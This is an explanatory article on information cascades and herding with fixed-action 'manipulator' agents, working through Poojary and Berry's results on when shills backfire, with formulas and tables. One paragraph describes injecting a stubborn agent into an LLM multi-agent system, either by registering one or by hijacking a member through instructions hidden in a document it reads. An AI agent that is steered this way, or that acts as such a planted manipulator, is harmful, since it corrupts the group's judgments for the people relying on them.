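# When stubborn manipulators backfire in social learning among AI agents

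## What are herds and cascades, and who are the stubborn agents?

Social learning means forming a judgment partly from what other agents have said or done. A shopper who cannot test a product looks at how many people have bought it, and a program answering a question may look at other programs' earlier answers. This is mostly sensible, since other agents' choices reflect things they know, but it also gives anyone who wants a particular outcome a way to influence others' judgments. The seller of a poor product can hire shills to buy it (or appear to) regardless of its quality, hoping that real customers will take the purchases as a recommendation.

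Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, proved that in a standard model of social learning, adding a small enough share of shills who always buy makes real customers less likely to settle on buying. This happens because customers who allow for shills give every purchase less weight. Understanding the effect requires first understanding the model without shills.

### The sequential model

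Two papers of 1992 set up the model independently. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, begins with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everybody knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with a private tip about which is better, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the tip he infers from her choice, so he relies on the 51% chance and also goes to A. He would have gone there with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did, as does everyone after. All hundred eat at A, though their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

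Banerjee's formal model has a continuum of options, of which one is right. Work on shills mostly builds on a simpler model from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In this simpler model, an item is either good or bad, with equal probability. Agents arrive in a fixed order, and each decides once whether to buy. Each has a private signal, high or low, which is correct with probability p, between one half and one. Given the item's quality, the signals are independent. Each agent also sees all earlier choices, but not the signals behind them, and takes whichever action is more likely to be right.

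Bayes' rule, which revises a probability given new evidence, is simple here. The odds that the item is good start at 1:1. A high signal multiplies them by p/(1 − p), and a low signal divides them by the same number. At p = 0.7 that factor is 7/3. One high and one low signal cancel exactly, so an agent only needs to know the number of high signals minus the number of low signals.

The remaining case is a tie, when an agent's evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the agent then follows its own signal, as in Banerjee's model and Poojary and Berry's. The first four agents then fare as follows.

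The first agent has no history to look at, so she buys if her signal is high and declines if it is low. Every later agent can infer her signal from her choice.

Suppose the first agent bought. If the second agent also has a high signal, he buys. If his signal is low, the evidence balances, and he follows his own signal and declines. His choice therefore reveals his signal too.

The third agent may now see two purchases, which she correctly reads as two high signals. If her own signal is low, she has two highs against one low, so the odds are 7:3 that the item is good and she buys. She would also have bought on a high signal, so her signal doesn't affect her choice. Likewise, after two refusals she refuses whatever her own signal is. If one of the first two agents buys and the other refuses, their signals cancel and she is in the same position as the first agent.

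The fourth agent, looking at three purchases in a row, knows that the third would have bought whatever her signal was. Her purchase therefore tells him nothing. He has the same evidence from the history as she had, two high signals, and he buys regardless of his own. So does the fifth agent, and so does the thousandth. (If the first two split, the fourth agent stands where the second did, with one informative choice to weigh against his own signal.)

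An information cascade is a state in which an agent's best choice no longer depends on its private signal. It starts as soon as one action leads the other by two. A lead of one is too small, because an opposing signal balances the evidence and the agent then acts on that signal. Once the cascade begins, the public evidence stops growing. At p = 0.7, two high signals put the odds at 49:9, or 84.5% in favour of the item, and the odds stay there however many more agents buy.

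The chance of ending in the wrong cascade follows from taking the agents two at a time. Both members of a pair have correct signals with probability p², and the right cascade starts. Both have incorrect signals with probability (1 − p)², and the wrong one starts. Otherwise they split, and the next pair begins afresh. The probability of a wrong cascade is therefore

(1 − p)² / [(1 − p)² + p²],

which at p = 0.7 is 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%. An agent with nobody to watch would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others roughly halves the error. It falls well short of what the group could achieve, though. If the agents could see one another's signals and not just the actions, the error would shrink towards zero as the group grew.

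Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch had agents toss a coin when their evidence was balanced. A second agent with a low signal therefore sometimes buys after the first agent has bought, so two purchases in a row can rest on one high and one low signal. This tie rule makes the wrong cascade more common.

| Accuracy of a signal (p) | Error of an agent acting alone | Wrong cascade, ties follow the signal | Wrong cascade, ties go to a coin toss |
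|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 30.8% | 36.8% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 15.5% | 24.7% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.2% | 6.0% |

Cascades also start early. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the thirty years of work that followed, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that even with very poor signals, fewer than four agents on average act on their own information before a cascade begins. The order of the signals can therefore determine the outcome. Two high signals followed by two low ones lead everybody to buy, while the reverse order leads everybody to decline. But a little new information can break a cascade. If the whole queue sees one extra low signal during a buying cascade, the lead of high signals over low ones drops from two to one, and the next agent's own signal affects its choice again.

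Shills seem able to exploit this. If no customer suspected them, two at the front of the queue would always determine what later customers chose.

### Herds that are not cascades

A herd is a run of agents that all take the same action, while "cascade" describes why they do it. Usage varies across the literature. Banerjee's "herd behavior" is close to what others call a cascade, and the 2021 survey reserves "herd" for cases where everyone acts alike forever.

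In the model above a cascade always produces a herd, but a herd can form without a cascade, sometimes by luck. If five agents each see only their own signal, p is 0.7 and the item is good, all five will buy about 17% of the time. A herd also forms when signals vary in strength and there is no limit to how strong one can be. Then no agent is ever certain to ignore its signal, yet from some point on all of them take the right action. If strength varies continuously up to some limit, the agents may instead enter what economists call a limit cascade. Each agent could still act differently from the others, but the chance of this shrinks so fast that eventually none does, and the group may keep taking the wrong action forever.

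An agent can also be in a cascade without following the herd. Bikhchandani and colleagues, in the first version of the survey, describe a setting in which each adoption makes the next one less profitable. After a long string of adoptions, an agent may refuse to adopt regardless of its signal, which puts it in a cascade and breaks the herd.

Someone who sees only the actions often cannot tell these cases apart, so Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, elicited their subjects' beliefs as well as their choices. The difference matters in practice because agents may also act alike out of conformity, the tendency to adopt the majority view. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch argued that conformity of this kind becomes harder to disrupt the longer it lasts. A cascade does not, because its thousandth member has no better evidence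 than its third. Uniform answers from a group of AI agents could come from either conformity or a cascade, and only experiments can show which.

### Agents that never change their choice

A shill is one example of a fixed-action agent, which always takes the same action or holds the same opinion. Several fields have studied such agents, each with its own terms. The engineers Poojary and Berry call theirs fake agents and cite earlier work on "crazy agents", "stubborn agents" and "zealots". Other names include inflexibles, radicals, partisans and committed agents.

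The same name can refer to agents that behave differently. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the physics literature, trace how "zealot" changed its meaning. In a 2003 paper by Mauro Mobilia, zealots could lose their favoured opinion, but they drifted back to it at a given rate without anyone persuading them. By 2007 the word had come to mean an agent that never changes its opinion. An older result about zealots may therefore concern a less stubborn agent than a shill. "Stubborn" is also ambiguous. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019) distinguishes a fully stubborn agent, which never changes its opinion, from a partially stubborn one, which keeps giving weight to its initial opinion but remains open to change. Here, only agents that never change count as fixed-action agents.

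Starnini and colleagues also distinguish one-sided zealotry, in which all the zealots hold the same opinion, from mixed zealotry, in which rival groups hold different opinions. Shills working for a single seller are an example of the one-sided kind.

Stubborn agents also differ in motive. In *Collective beliefs and individual stubbornness in the dynamics of public debates* (2010), the inflexible agents are sincere. They have accepted a claim that science has settled the question, and no further argument changes their minds. In *How trust networks shape students' opinions* (2025), partisans may believe what they profess or may knowingly spread a false opinion to disrupt a network. The equations are usually the same for both motives. From here on, a manipulator is a fixed-action agent that somebody has put in place to bring about a preferred outcome. We can therefore ask whether whoever placed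 it got that outcome, a question that hardly arises for a sincere zealot.

The models also differ in how the learners, the agents who do revise their choices, respond to others. In much of the physics literature, learners follow a mechanical rule, such as copying a randomly chosen neighbour, without considering why the neighbour holds its view. In Poojary and Berry's model, learners know how common fake purchases are and allow for them. This difference explains much of the disagreement between models about whether stubbornness benefits the stubborn agents.

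Herds and cascades do not require human agents. Krishnamurthy, Namvar Gharehshiran and Hamdi (2014), in *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks*, treated social learning as a problem for multi-agent sensing systems in general. They pointed out that once the agents herd, their actions carry no information about their private observations, so any estimate of the state of the world based on those actions stops changing. They also described a problem that cannot arise in a queue where each agent acts only once. Suppose a diner posts a poor rating of a restaurant. A second diner, influenced by it, visits and posts another poor rating. The first diner takes this as confirmation and posts a third, so one opinion has entered the record several times.

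Systems built from large language models (LLMs) have many such loops. An LLM agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal, for instance by calling a tool, reading the result or writing a message. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or work from a shared record. An outsider can place an injected agent in such a system by registering an extra participant where membership is open, or by taking over an existing member, perhaps through instructions hidden in a document it reads. The injected agent can then argue for the same answer in every round, whatever the evidence.

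### Two senses of backfire

The share of manipulators, ε, is the probability that any given arrival is a manipulator. Q(ε) is the probability that the learners end up in the manipulators' preferred cascade. Q(ε) covers only the learners because total purchases would include the manipulators' own and so be misleading.

Overall backfire means that Q(ε) is lower than Q(0), so the manipulators' employer would have done better to use none. Marginal backfire means that Q is lower with slightly more manipulators than with slightly fewer. Either can happen without the other. For a bad item with p = 0.7, Q(0) is 15.5%. The other figures here are invented for illustration. If a 2% share of manipulators gave 14% and a 3% share gave 14.4%, both shares would backfire overall, even though the increase from 2% to 3% helped. If a 40% share gave 35% and a 41% share gave 31%, the increase would backfire marginally,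 but the campaign would still do much better than with no manipulators. Poojary and Berry found both kinds of backfire in their model.

The preferred outcome can be the correct one. The seller of a good item starts from a Q(0) of 84.5% at the same p, and hiring shills can lower Q for that seller just as it can for the seller of a bad item.

Psychologists use "backfire effect" differently, to mean that a person who is corrected comes to hold the mistaken belief more firmly. This suggests a fault in the person's reasoning. The learners in the cascade model apply Bayes' rule correctly to a record of purchases, some of which may be fake, and they aren't reacting against the shills.

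## How can adding manipulators lower their own chances?

Poojary and Berry add manipulators to the queue of buyers. Each arrival is a manipulator with probability ε and reports "buy" (Y) regardless of the item's quality. All other arrivals are learners, who report honestly whether they bought (Y) or declined (N). Learners know ε but cannot tell which reported purchases are fake, and they follow their own signal when the evidence is evenly balanced. Poojary and Berry note that the model also covers a recommendation system into which someone inserts fake actions.

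### How much a purchase is worth

Suppose no cascade has begun, so every learner acts on its own signal. A good item then gets a Y if the arrival is a manipulator, or is a learner with a high signal. The probability of this is

a = ε + (1 − ε)p = p + (1 − p)ε.

A bad item gets an N only if the arrival is a learner with a low signal, which has probability

b = p(1 − ε).

A bad item therefore gets a Y with probability 1 − b, and each Y on the record multiplies the odds that the item is good by a/(1 − b). At p = 0.7 and ε = 10%, this factor is 0.73/0.37, or about 1.97. Without manipulators, it would be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

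A refusal is as informative as it would be without manipulators. Manipulators never decline, so every N on the record comes from a learner with a low signal. A bad item gets an N with probability p(1 − ε) and a good one with probability (1 − p)(1 − ε). The factor 1 − ε cancels in the ratio, so an N still multiplies the odds that the item is bad by p/(1 − p).

Odds multiply, so their logarithms add. If one honest signal counts as one unit of evidence, an N is worth 1 and a Y is worth

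η = log(a/(1 − b)) / log(p/(1 − p)).

This is the discount weight. At p = 0.7 it is 1 with no manipulators, 0.80 when they make up 10% of arrivals and 0.5 at 31.4%, and it approaches zero as ε approaches 1. The whole record boils down to one number,

h = η × (number of Ys) − (number of Ns),

which behaves like a random walk. It starts at zero, moves up by η on a Y and moves down by 1 on an N. A learner's own signal is worth 1 in either direction, so once h is above 1 a low signal cannot stop a learner from buying, and once h is below −1 a high signal cannot persuade it to buy. A cascade begins when the walk passes either mark, and the walk then stops.

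Adding manipulators makes upward steps in the walk more frequent, which helps the manipulators, but also shorter, which hurts them. The frequency rises smoothly with ε. The number of upward steps needed to pass 1 is a whole number, so it increases in jumps, and at a jump the manipulators can lose more than they gain.

### A handful of manipulators

With no manipulators, one Y and one N cancel exactly. With any positive ε, however small, one of each leaves the walk at η − 1, just below zero. One more N then takes it past −1 and starts a refusal cascade, which would take two more Ns without manipulators. A buying cascade still needs two more Ys.

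For a bad item at p = 0.7, the first two arrivals both buy 9% of the time, both decline 49% and split 42%. Without manipulators, a split returns the queue to its starting position, so the chance of a buying cascade is 15.5%.

With a very small share of manipulators, a split leaves the walk just below zero. From there a buying cascade requires a Y followed by another Y (9%), or a Y followed by an N, which puts the walk just below zero again (21%). If x is the chance of a buying cascade from that position, x = 9% + 21% × x, which gives 11.4%. The chance from the start is therefore

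9% + 42% × 11.4% = 13.8%.

For a good item the same calculation gives 49% + 42% × 62.0%, or 75.1%, down from 84.5%.

By Poojary and Berry's Theorem 2, a small enough positive share of manipulators makes their preferred cascade less likely than if there were none. This holds for any signal accuracy p between one half and one, whether the item is good or bad. The core of the theorem is a comparison between having no manipulators and having very few. Let q be the chance of a high signal (p for a good item, 1 − p for a bad one) and let u = p(1 − p). Without manipulators, the chance of a buying cascade is q²/(1 − 2u). As the manipulators' share ε shrinks towards zero, the chance tends to q²(1 + u)/(1 − u), which is always smaller because (1 + u)(1 − 2u) = 1 − u − 2u² is less than 1 − u.

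The theorem does not give the size of that share, and for a bad item it is small. At p = 0.7 the chance is 14.5% when 1% of arrivals are manipulators and 15.3% at 2%, and it regains the original 15.5% at about 2.3%. At 5% it is 17.7%, and at 10% it is 22.0%. Overall backfire is thus confined to shares below about 2%. Beyond that, manipulation on behalf of a bad item pays, even though the chance drops sharply at certain larger shares. The danger zone also shrinks as signals improve: it ends at 5.3% when p = 0.6, at 0.7% when p = 0.8 and at 0.1% when p = 0.9. (If signals are right less than about 53% of the time, a second zone opens up at a share of about one third.)

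The seller of a good item fares much worse. When everyone allows for the manipulators, they usually lower this seller's chance and at best raise it slightly. At p = 0.7, the chance is below the 84.5% it would be without manipulators at almost every share. It is higher only when manipulators make up between 29.8% and 31.4% of arrivals, and it peaks at 85.2%.

### When the learners need one more purchase

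Larger shares bring marginal backfire. Starting from zero, two Ys in a row start a buying cascade as long as η is above one half. Once η falls to one half they bring the walk only to 1, and the cascade needs a third. In general it needs r + 1 Ys in a row once η has fallen to 1/r. To find the share at which this happens, write α for p/(1 − p) and set a/(1 − b) equal to α^(1/r). Solving for ε gives Poojary and Berry's thresholds:

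ε_r = (α − α^(1/r)) / (α^(1 + 1/r) − 1).

The first threshold, ε₁, is zero, and crossing it causes the loss in Theorem 2. At p = 0.7, the next four thresholds are 31.4%, 48.1%, 58.3% and 65.1%.

When the first two arrivals buy and the third is a learner with a low signal, the learner's choice depends on the share of manipulators. If 31% of arrivals are manipulators, it estimates a 50.2% chance that the item is good and buys, as does everyone after it. If 32% are manipulators, it estimates a 49.7% chance and declines. Its choice then reveals its signal, which gives later arrivals one more piece of evidence about the item. That one extra percentage point lowers the manipulators' chance of success with a bad item from 36.0% to 22.0%.

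Poojary and Berry, in *Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades*, the longer journal version of their work, explain the drop by comparing the sequences of Ys and Ns that start a buying cascade just below and just above a threshold. Every sequence that starts one just above the threshold also starts one just below it, but some do so only below it. The frequency of Ys hardly changes over so small an interval, so the total chance of a buying cascade must fall.

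The size of the drop follows from listing the sequences that end in a buying cascade. Write p_f for the probability of a Y while learners act on their signals, which is a for a good item and 1 − b for a bad one. Suppose the walk needs R Ys in a row. It gets them with probability p_f^R. Otherwise an N interrupts the run, and there are R places where that N can fall. The N leaves the walk at or below zero, and another N would end in a refusal cascade unless the walk had first climbed back to zero or above. If it does climb back, a new attempt begins. Close to the threshold ε_r, every attempt after the first needs r Ys, so the chance S of success from the second attempt onwards satisfies

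S = p_f^r × [1 + r(1 − p_f)S], and hence S = p_f^r / [1 − r(1 − p_f)p_f^r].

Just below the threshold the first attempt also needs r Ys, and the chance from the start is simply S:

Q(just below ε_r) = p_f^r / [1 − r(1 − p_f)p_f^r].

Just above it, the first attempt needs r + 1, so the chance from the start is p_f^(r+1) × [1 + (r + 1)(1 − p_f)S]. Measured against the chance just below, this comes to

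Q(just above ε_r) = Q(just below ε_r) × p_f × [1 + (1 − p_f)p_f^r].

The fraction of their chance that the manipulators lose at the threshold is therefore

δ_r = (1 − p_f)(1 − p_f^(r+1)).

At p = 0.7, p_f is 0.520 and δ₂ is 41% for a bad item at ε₂. For a good item, p_f is 0.794 and the loss is 10%.

| Share of manipulators | Ys in a row needed, below and above | Bad item, just below | Bad item, just above | Good item, just below | Good item, just above |
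|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no manipulators, then very few) | 2 and 2 | 15.5% | 13.8% | 84.5% | 75.1% |
| 31.4% (ε₂) | 2 and 3 | 36.5% | 21.5% | 85.2% | 76.5% |
| 48.1% (ε₃) | 3 and 4 | 35.9% | 25.0% | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| 58.3% (ε₄) | 4 and 5 | 35.5% | 27.0% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| 65.1% (ε₅) | 5 and 6 | 35.3% | 28.3% | 82.3% | 78.1% |

For a bad item, the seller's chance of success is 15.5% without manipulators. The best share of manipulators is just under 31.4%, where the chance more than doubles. A slightly larger share cuts that chance by two fifths, but at every share from 31.4% up, it stays well above 15.5%. The drops are therefore marginal backfire without overall backfire.

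Between the thresholds, the chance mostly rises with ε, but there are infinitely many smaller drops, caused by records that already contain a refusal. For example, when ε is 18.5%, η is two thirds, and a record of two Ys and one N stands at one third. One more Y is enough for a cascade when ε is just below 18.5%, but two are needed when it is just above, so the chance for a bad item falls from 28.9% to 24.5%.

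Better signals make the learners harder to convince, so for a given ε, a cascade needs more Ys in a row as p rises. A refusal becomes stronger evidence as p approaches 1, while a purchase can shift the odds by at most a factor of 1/ε, because every manipulator still gives a bad item a Y. With a 30% share of manipulators, a cascade needs two Ys in a row at p = 0.7 and three at p = 0.9.

### When almost every purchase is fake

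Manipulators keep some influence even when they make up 90% of arrivals, although learners can then infer almost nothing from a purchase. At p = 0.7 and that share, η is about 0.05 and a buying cascade needs 21 Ys in a row. Runs of that length are common because nine arrivals in ten always buy. On average only about two of the 21 are learners, so a cascade requires roughly as many purchases by learners as it would in a queue without manipulators.

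The two effects balance as ε approaches 1. The number of Ys needed, r, grows without limit, while the chance of an N at each step shrinks towards zero. Their product r(1 − p_f) settles at a fixed number t, the average number of refusals in the time that the walk would take to climb from zero to 1. The probability p_f^r of an unbroken run then tends to e^(−t), and both threshold formulas tend to

1 / (e^t − t).

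For a good item, t = (log α)/(α − 1). For a bad item, t is α times as large because low signals are α times as common. At p = 0.7, t is 0.64 for the good item and 1.48 for the bad one, and the chance of a buying cascade tends to 79.8% and 34.2%, respectively. The drops also shrink toward zero, since δ_r tends to zero.

The manipulators do even better in this limit when signals are poor. Poojary and Berry note that a bad item can then be more likely to end in a buying cascade than in a refusal cascade. According to the formula, this happens when p is below about 57%. So the learners' discounting limits the effect of a flood of fake purchases but doesn't eliminate it. A campaign this size would be expensive, and the model leaves out that cost.

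### How exact must the balance be?

Theorem 2 depends on the fact that a Y and an N cancel exactly when there are no manipulators. Even an arbitrarily small share of manipulators breaks this balance. Poojary and Berry contrast this with an earlier model in which recording errors are equally likely in both directions. In that model, the chance of a cascade does not jump when the first errors appear, because the errors weaken a Y and an N equally and the two still cancel.

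The backfire does not depend on learners following their own signal when the evidence balances, since it is larger under two other tie rules. If learners toss a coin, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed, a bad item at p = 0.7 has a 24.7% chance of a buying cascade without manipulators. A very small share of manipulators cuts this to 12.6%, and at a 10% share the chance is still only about 20%. If learners who face a tie copy the previous buyer, the chance falls from 30% to 11.4%. Under both rules, a learner with a low signal may buy after seeing one purchase, but any suspicion that the purchase is fake tips the evidence against buying.

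The starting odds matter even more. Poojary and Berry set the price so that a buyer with no information is exactly indifferent, and their results hold for any prior odds as long as the price keeps that balance. Otherwise, they note, the walk starts away from zero. Suppose buyers begin by giving the item a 51% chance of being good, the figure in Banerjee's restaurant example, while the price would make them indifferent at 50%. Without manipulators a single purchase now starts a cascade, because a low signal cancels it and the extra 1% decides. A bad item at p = 0.7 succeeds 38.0% of the time. If 5% of arrivals are manipulators, one purchase is no longer enough, and the chance drops to 17.7%. It never gets back to 38.0%, however many manipulators the seller adds. (Tiny shares, below about 0.7%, do help slightly.)

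If buyers start at 49% instead, a single refusal can be enough to make all later buyers refuse, and a bad item succeeds only 11.4% of the time without manipulators. Any share of manipulators now raises that chance, and a 5% share raises it to 14.4%. A two-point difference in the starting belief therefore determines whether manipulators backfire overall at nearly every share or at none. For a seller equally likely to face buyers who start at 49% or 51%, the average chance is 24.7% without manipulators and 16.0% with a 5% share. The 2% limit from the exactly balanced case may thus understate the seller's risk. Poojary and Berry revisit both assumptions in *Welfare effects of ex-ante bias and tie-breaking rules on Observational Learning*.

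The thresholds would also be less sharp with real buyers. The fall at 31.4% requires every learner to act one way at a 50.2% chance and the opposite way at 49.7%. If small differences in taste or attention affected such close decisions, about half of the nearly indifferent learners would buy on both sides of the threshold, and the sudden drop would become gradual or perhaps disappear. The same goes for shares close to zero, where learners would have to act on a one-in-a-million chance that a purchase is fake.

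Han (2024), in *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents*, adds a rival group of manipulators, a share β of arrivals, who always decline. Refusals may then be fake too, so they become weaker evidence, just as purchases do. Han's thresholds are Poojary and Berry's multiplied by 1 − β, so a rival share of 20% lowers the 31.4% threshold to 25.1%. In Han's simulations of a bad item at p = 0.7, the drops shrink and the curve becomes smoother as β grows. More refusing manipulators also make a buying cascade less likely at most values of ε, as they intend.

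That last result does not extend to a rival who acts alone and on a small scale. Theorem 2 applies to refusals as well as purchases. If no one is faking purchases and a very small share of arrivals fake refusals, a bad item's chance of a buying cascade rises from 15.5% to 24.9%, because the fake refusals make honest ones less convincing.

### Signals of many strengths

All of these results assume that a signal is either high or low. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that real signals often have more than two possible values. For example, a manager's profit forecast for an investment may take many values, some much more persuasive than others.

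Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that a group can herd on the wrong action only if there is a limit to how persuasive a signal can be. They also allowed for "crazy" agents, who act without regard to the evidence, and showed that these agents do not affect what the group learns in the long run. So if signals can be arbitrarily strong, the learners eventually reject a bad item and accept a good one, whatever the share of manipulators. Poojary and Berry note that Smith and Sørensen did not ask how the chance of a cascade changes with the share of crazy agents.

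When signals have a maximum strength, wrong herds are possible again. Whether manipulators matter again depends on how the public evidence behaves near the border of the cascade region. In the two-signal model, the evidence jumps across the border. *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (2020) examines a family of finely graded signals and reports that the public belief quickly gets close to the border but never crosses it, which is the limit cascade of the previous section.

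In such a case, the manipulators don't affect the eventual outcome, because the odds implied by a bad item's record must average 1 with or without them. Each record the queue could produce implies some odds that the item is good, equal to the record's probability if the item is good divided by its probability if the item is bad. For a bad item, the average weights each record's odds by that second probability. The weights cancel the denominators, leaving the sum of all the records' probabilities if the item is good, which is 1.

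Suppose the most persuasive signal possible has an accuracy of 0.7. A learner with the strongest low signal will still buy if the public odds exceed 7:3, and one with the strongest high signal will still decline if they are below 3:7. Without any jump across the border, the public odds end up at one of these two values. If the learners settle on buying with probability Q, the average is

Q × 7/3 + (1 − Q) × 3/7 = 1,

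and the only solution is Q = 30%. The share ε does not appear. Nor can manipulators cause a jump where there was none, because they make each purchase move the odds by less and leave the effect of a refusal unchanged. Both kinds of backfire disappear, along with any benefit to the manipulators.

The same average explains the numbers in the two-signal model. Without manipulators, cascades there begin at odds of 49:9 or 9:49, well past the border on both sides, so the average is 1 when the chance of a buying cascade is only 15.5%. Just below the 31.4% threshold, a buying cascade begins at barely more than 7:3, so it takes little evidence to start one and more bad items reach that point. Just above the threshold, a buying cascade doesn't begin until the odds reach about 3.6:1, and fewer bad items get that far. Manipulators' gains and losses in this model come entirely from how far the last step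 before a cascade overshoots the border, and the steps are large because there are only two signal values.

Signals with three or four possible values would still produce jumps, so backfire could still occur in some form. But it occurs only when evidence arrives in discrete amounts and learners switch from one action to the other at a precise point, so it is not a general consequence of rational discounting.

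Differences in what learners want can also prevent a cascade. Smith and Sørensen (2000) let agents have different preferences and found that learning can stall without one. Beliefs may settle at a point where no one can draw a decisive lesson from the history, while agents of each type keep splitting between two actions. Manipulators in such a population would have no single cascade to aim for.

The market may also take a very long time to settle. Smith and Sørensen showed that even where a correct herd is inevitable, the expected time before it starts is infinite unless some signals are conclusive. *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* finds that when signals can be arbitrarily strong, the probability that the next agent acts differently is still significant after eight identical actions in a row. Manipulators could therefore help or hurt a seller who only cares about the next hundred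 customers, even where they don't change where the market finally settles.

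## Do the learners gain when the manipulators lose?

Learners gain when a very small share of manipulators backfires on the seller of a bad item. But when the item is good, and the manipulators are pushing the right choice, the same share makes learners less likely to settle on buying it. Learners do not know which kind of item they face. At p = 0.7, if half of all items are good, the proportion of learners who end up choosing correctly drops from 84.5% to 80.6%.

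A very small share of manipulators always lowers the learners' average payoff. In Poojary and Berry's model, a learner gains half a unit by buying a good item, loses half a unit by buying a bad one, and gets nothing by declining. The manipulators reduce the chances of buying a good item and a bad item by the same proportion, 2u²/(1 − u) with u = p(1 − p). Because learners are more likely to buy good items than bad ones, they lose more from the good purchases they miss than they gain from the bad ones they avoid. Their average payoff falls by that same proportion, which is 11% at p = 0.7 and nearly a sixth when signals are barely better than guesses.

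| Share of manipulators (p = 0.7) | Learners settle on a good item | Learners settle on a bad item | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Very few | 75.1% | 13.8% | 80.6% |
| 10% | 79.4% | 22.0% | 78.7% |
| Just below 31.4% | 85.2% | 36.5% | 74.3% |
| Just above 31.4% | 76.5% | 21.5% | 77.5% |
| Nearly all | 79.8% | 34.2% | 72.8% |

At the 31.4% threshold, where learners start to need a third purchase, the manipulators lose and the learners gain. The chance of buying falls much further for a bad item than for a good one, and average accuracy rises by about three points. Poojary and Berry proved that accuracy also jumps up at every later threshold, but these jumps recover only part of the accuracy already lost to the manipulators. At p = 0.7, accuracy stays below 84.5% at every positive share of manipulators. It also stays above the 70% that a learner with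 nobody to watch would reach, even when almost every purchase is fake.

### When a few fakes make learners more accurate

These losses depend on the two assumptions that mattered for backfire: learners start out exactly indifferent, and they follow their own signal in a tie. In their 2023 paper, Poojary and Berry changed each assumption in turn and found that manipulators can then raise the average payoff.

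Manipulators can help learners who begin with a 51% belief that the item is good. Without manipulators, a single purchase starts a cascade among these learners, and their accuracy is only 75.6%, nine points lower than with a 50% belief. A 5% share of manipulators makes one purchase too weak to start a cascade and raises accuracy to 79.8%. The average payoff without manipulators is 0.133, compared with 0.172 for a 50% belief, and a share just above 2.2% raises it to about 0.156. A range of shares improves the outcome, but not all do. Just below 33.5%, for example, the average payoff is 0.129, lower than with no manipulators.

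Learners gain only if they initially lean towards the action that the manipulators push. If learners begin at 49%, the hasty cascades are refusals, and manipulators do nothing to make learners doubt those. A 5% share of manipulators then lowers accuracy from 75.6% to 75.1%.

Ties have a similar effect. If learners side with the history in a tie, then without manipulators everyone copies the first agent and accuracy is 70%, the same as acting alone. Poojary and Berry proved that in this case no share of manipulators can make any learner worse off on average. A learner can always ignore the history and act on its own signal, which gives it the same 70% accuracy it would have without manipulators.

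They left the original cascade model's tie rule, a coin toss, for future work. The same method of counting sequences shows that a very small number of manipulators also helps the learners under that rule.

| Starting belief and tie rule (p = 0.7) | Accuracy without manipulators | Accuracy with very few |
|---|---|---|
| Even, ties follow the signal | 84.5% | 80.6% |
| Even, ties go to a coin toss | 75.3% | 78.0% |
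| Even, ties follow the history | 70.0% | 75.3% |
| Tiny lean towards buying | 75.3% | 80.6% |
| Tiny lean against buying | 75.3% | 75.3% |

So a very small number of manipulators reduces accuracy only in the first row, where learners were already making the best use of one another's signals. That case is also fragile, because the slightest lean either way lowers accuracy by nine points. I wouldn't expect a real population to start there, so the loss in the first row is a poor guide to the effect a few manipulators have in general.

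### Why a less reliable record can help

Manipulators don't make learners worse off at every starting belief, although a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell seems to imply that they would. The theorem compares a source of information with a garbled copy, which somebody could produce from the original by adding random noise. It shows that nobody who faces a single decision can do better with the copy than with the original, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever is at stake. Manipulators seem to garble the record of purchases in this way, by putting purchases where there would have been refusals. Poojary and Berry point out that learners would always lose if the theorem carried over to a queue, so it must not carry over.

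The theorem takes the original source as given. But in a queue, the record consists of earlier learners' choices, which depended on the record they saw. Under the rule of siding with the history, an honest record contains one signal, the first agent's, followed by any number of copies. With a few manipulators present, a second learner with a low signal doesn't trust a single purchase enough to follow it, so its refusal adds a second signal to the record. Later learners then have several slightly unreliable signals instead of a single reliable one.

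Learners' interests also conflict. A learner that joins a cascade does what is best for itself, but it hides its signal from everyone behind it. At the 31.4% threshold, a learner with a low signal loses almost nothing by declining after two purchases, and doing so helps everyone who comes later. In an older model that Poojary and Berry cite, a fixed number of early agents must act on their own signals, as "guinea pigs", so that later agents have more information.

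Blackwell's theorem still applies to each learner separately. Poojary and Berry use it to show that a learner never gains by ignoring part of the record it has, and that later learners do at least as well on average as earlier ones.

### Could a platform add fakes on purpose?

Poojary and Berry suggest that an altruistic platform could insert fake actions where there are too few. In the journal version of their model, they work out three policies for a platform that knows p and the share of manipulators but not the item's quality. Buyers know which policy the platform uses.

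One policy rewrites some refusals as purchases, which has the same effect as adding manipulators. If 31% of arrivals are manipulators, rewriting one refusal in 69 raises the effective share to 32%, which crosses the threshold and lifts accuracy from 74.5% to 77.4%. A second policy deletes some purchases. With p = 0.6 and manipulators making up 90% of arrivals, deleting about 19% of purchases works best. The third policy rewrites some purchases as refusals. When manipulators are very rare, this removes the whole loss, because a purchase and a refusal can again cancel exactly. Across a wide range of signal accuracies, Poojary and Berry find that rewriting purchases as refusals works best when manipulators are rare, deleting purchases works best when they are common, and rewriting refusals as purchases works best in several intervals in between.

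All three gains depend on buyers believing what the platform tells them about its own tampering. The platform must also know the share of manipulators quite precisely, because shares just below a threshold are among the worst.

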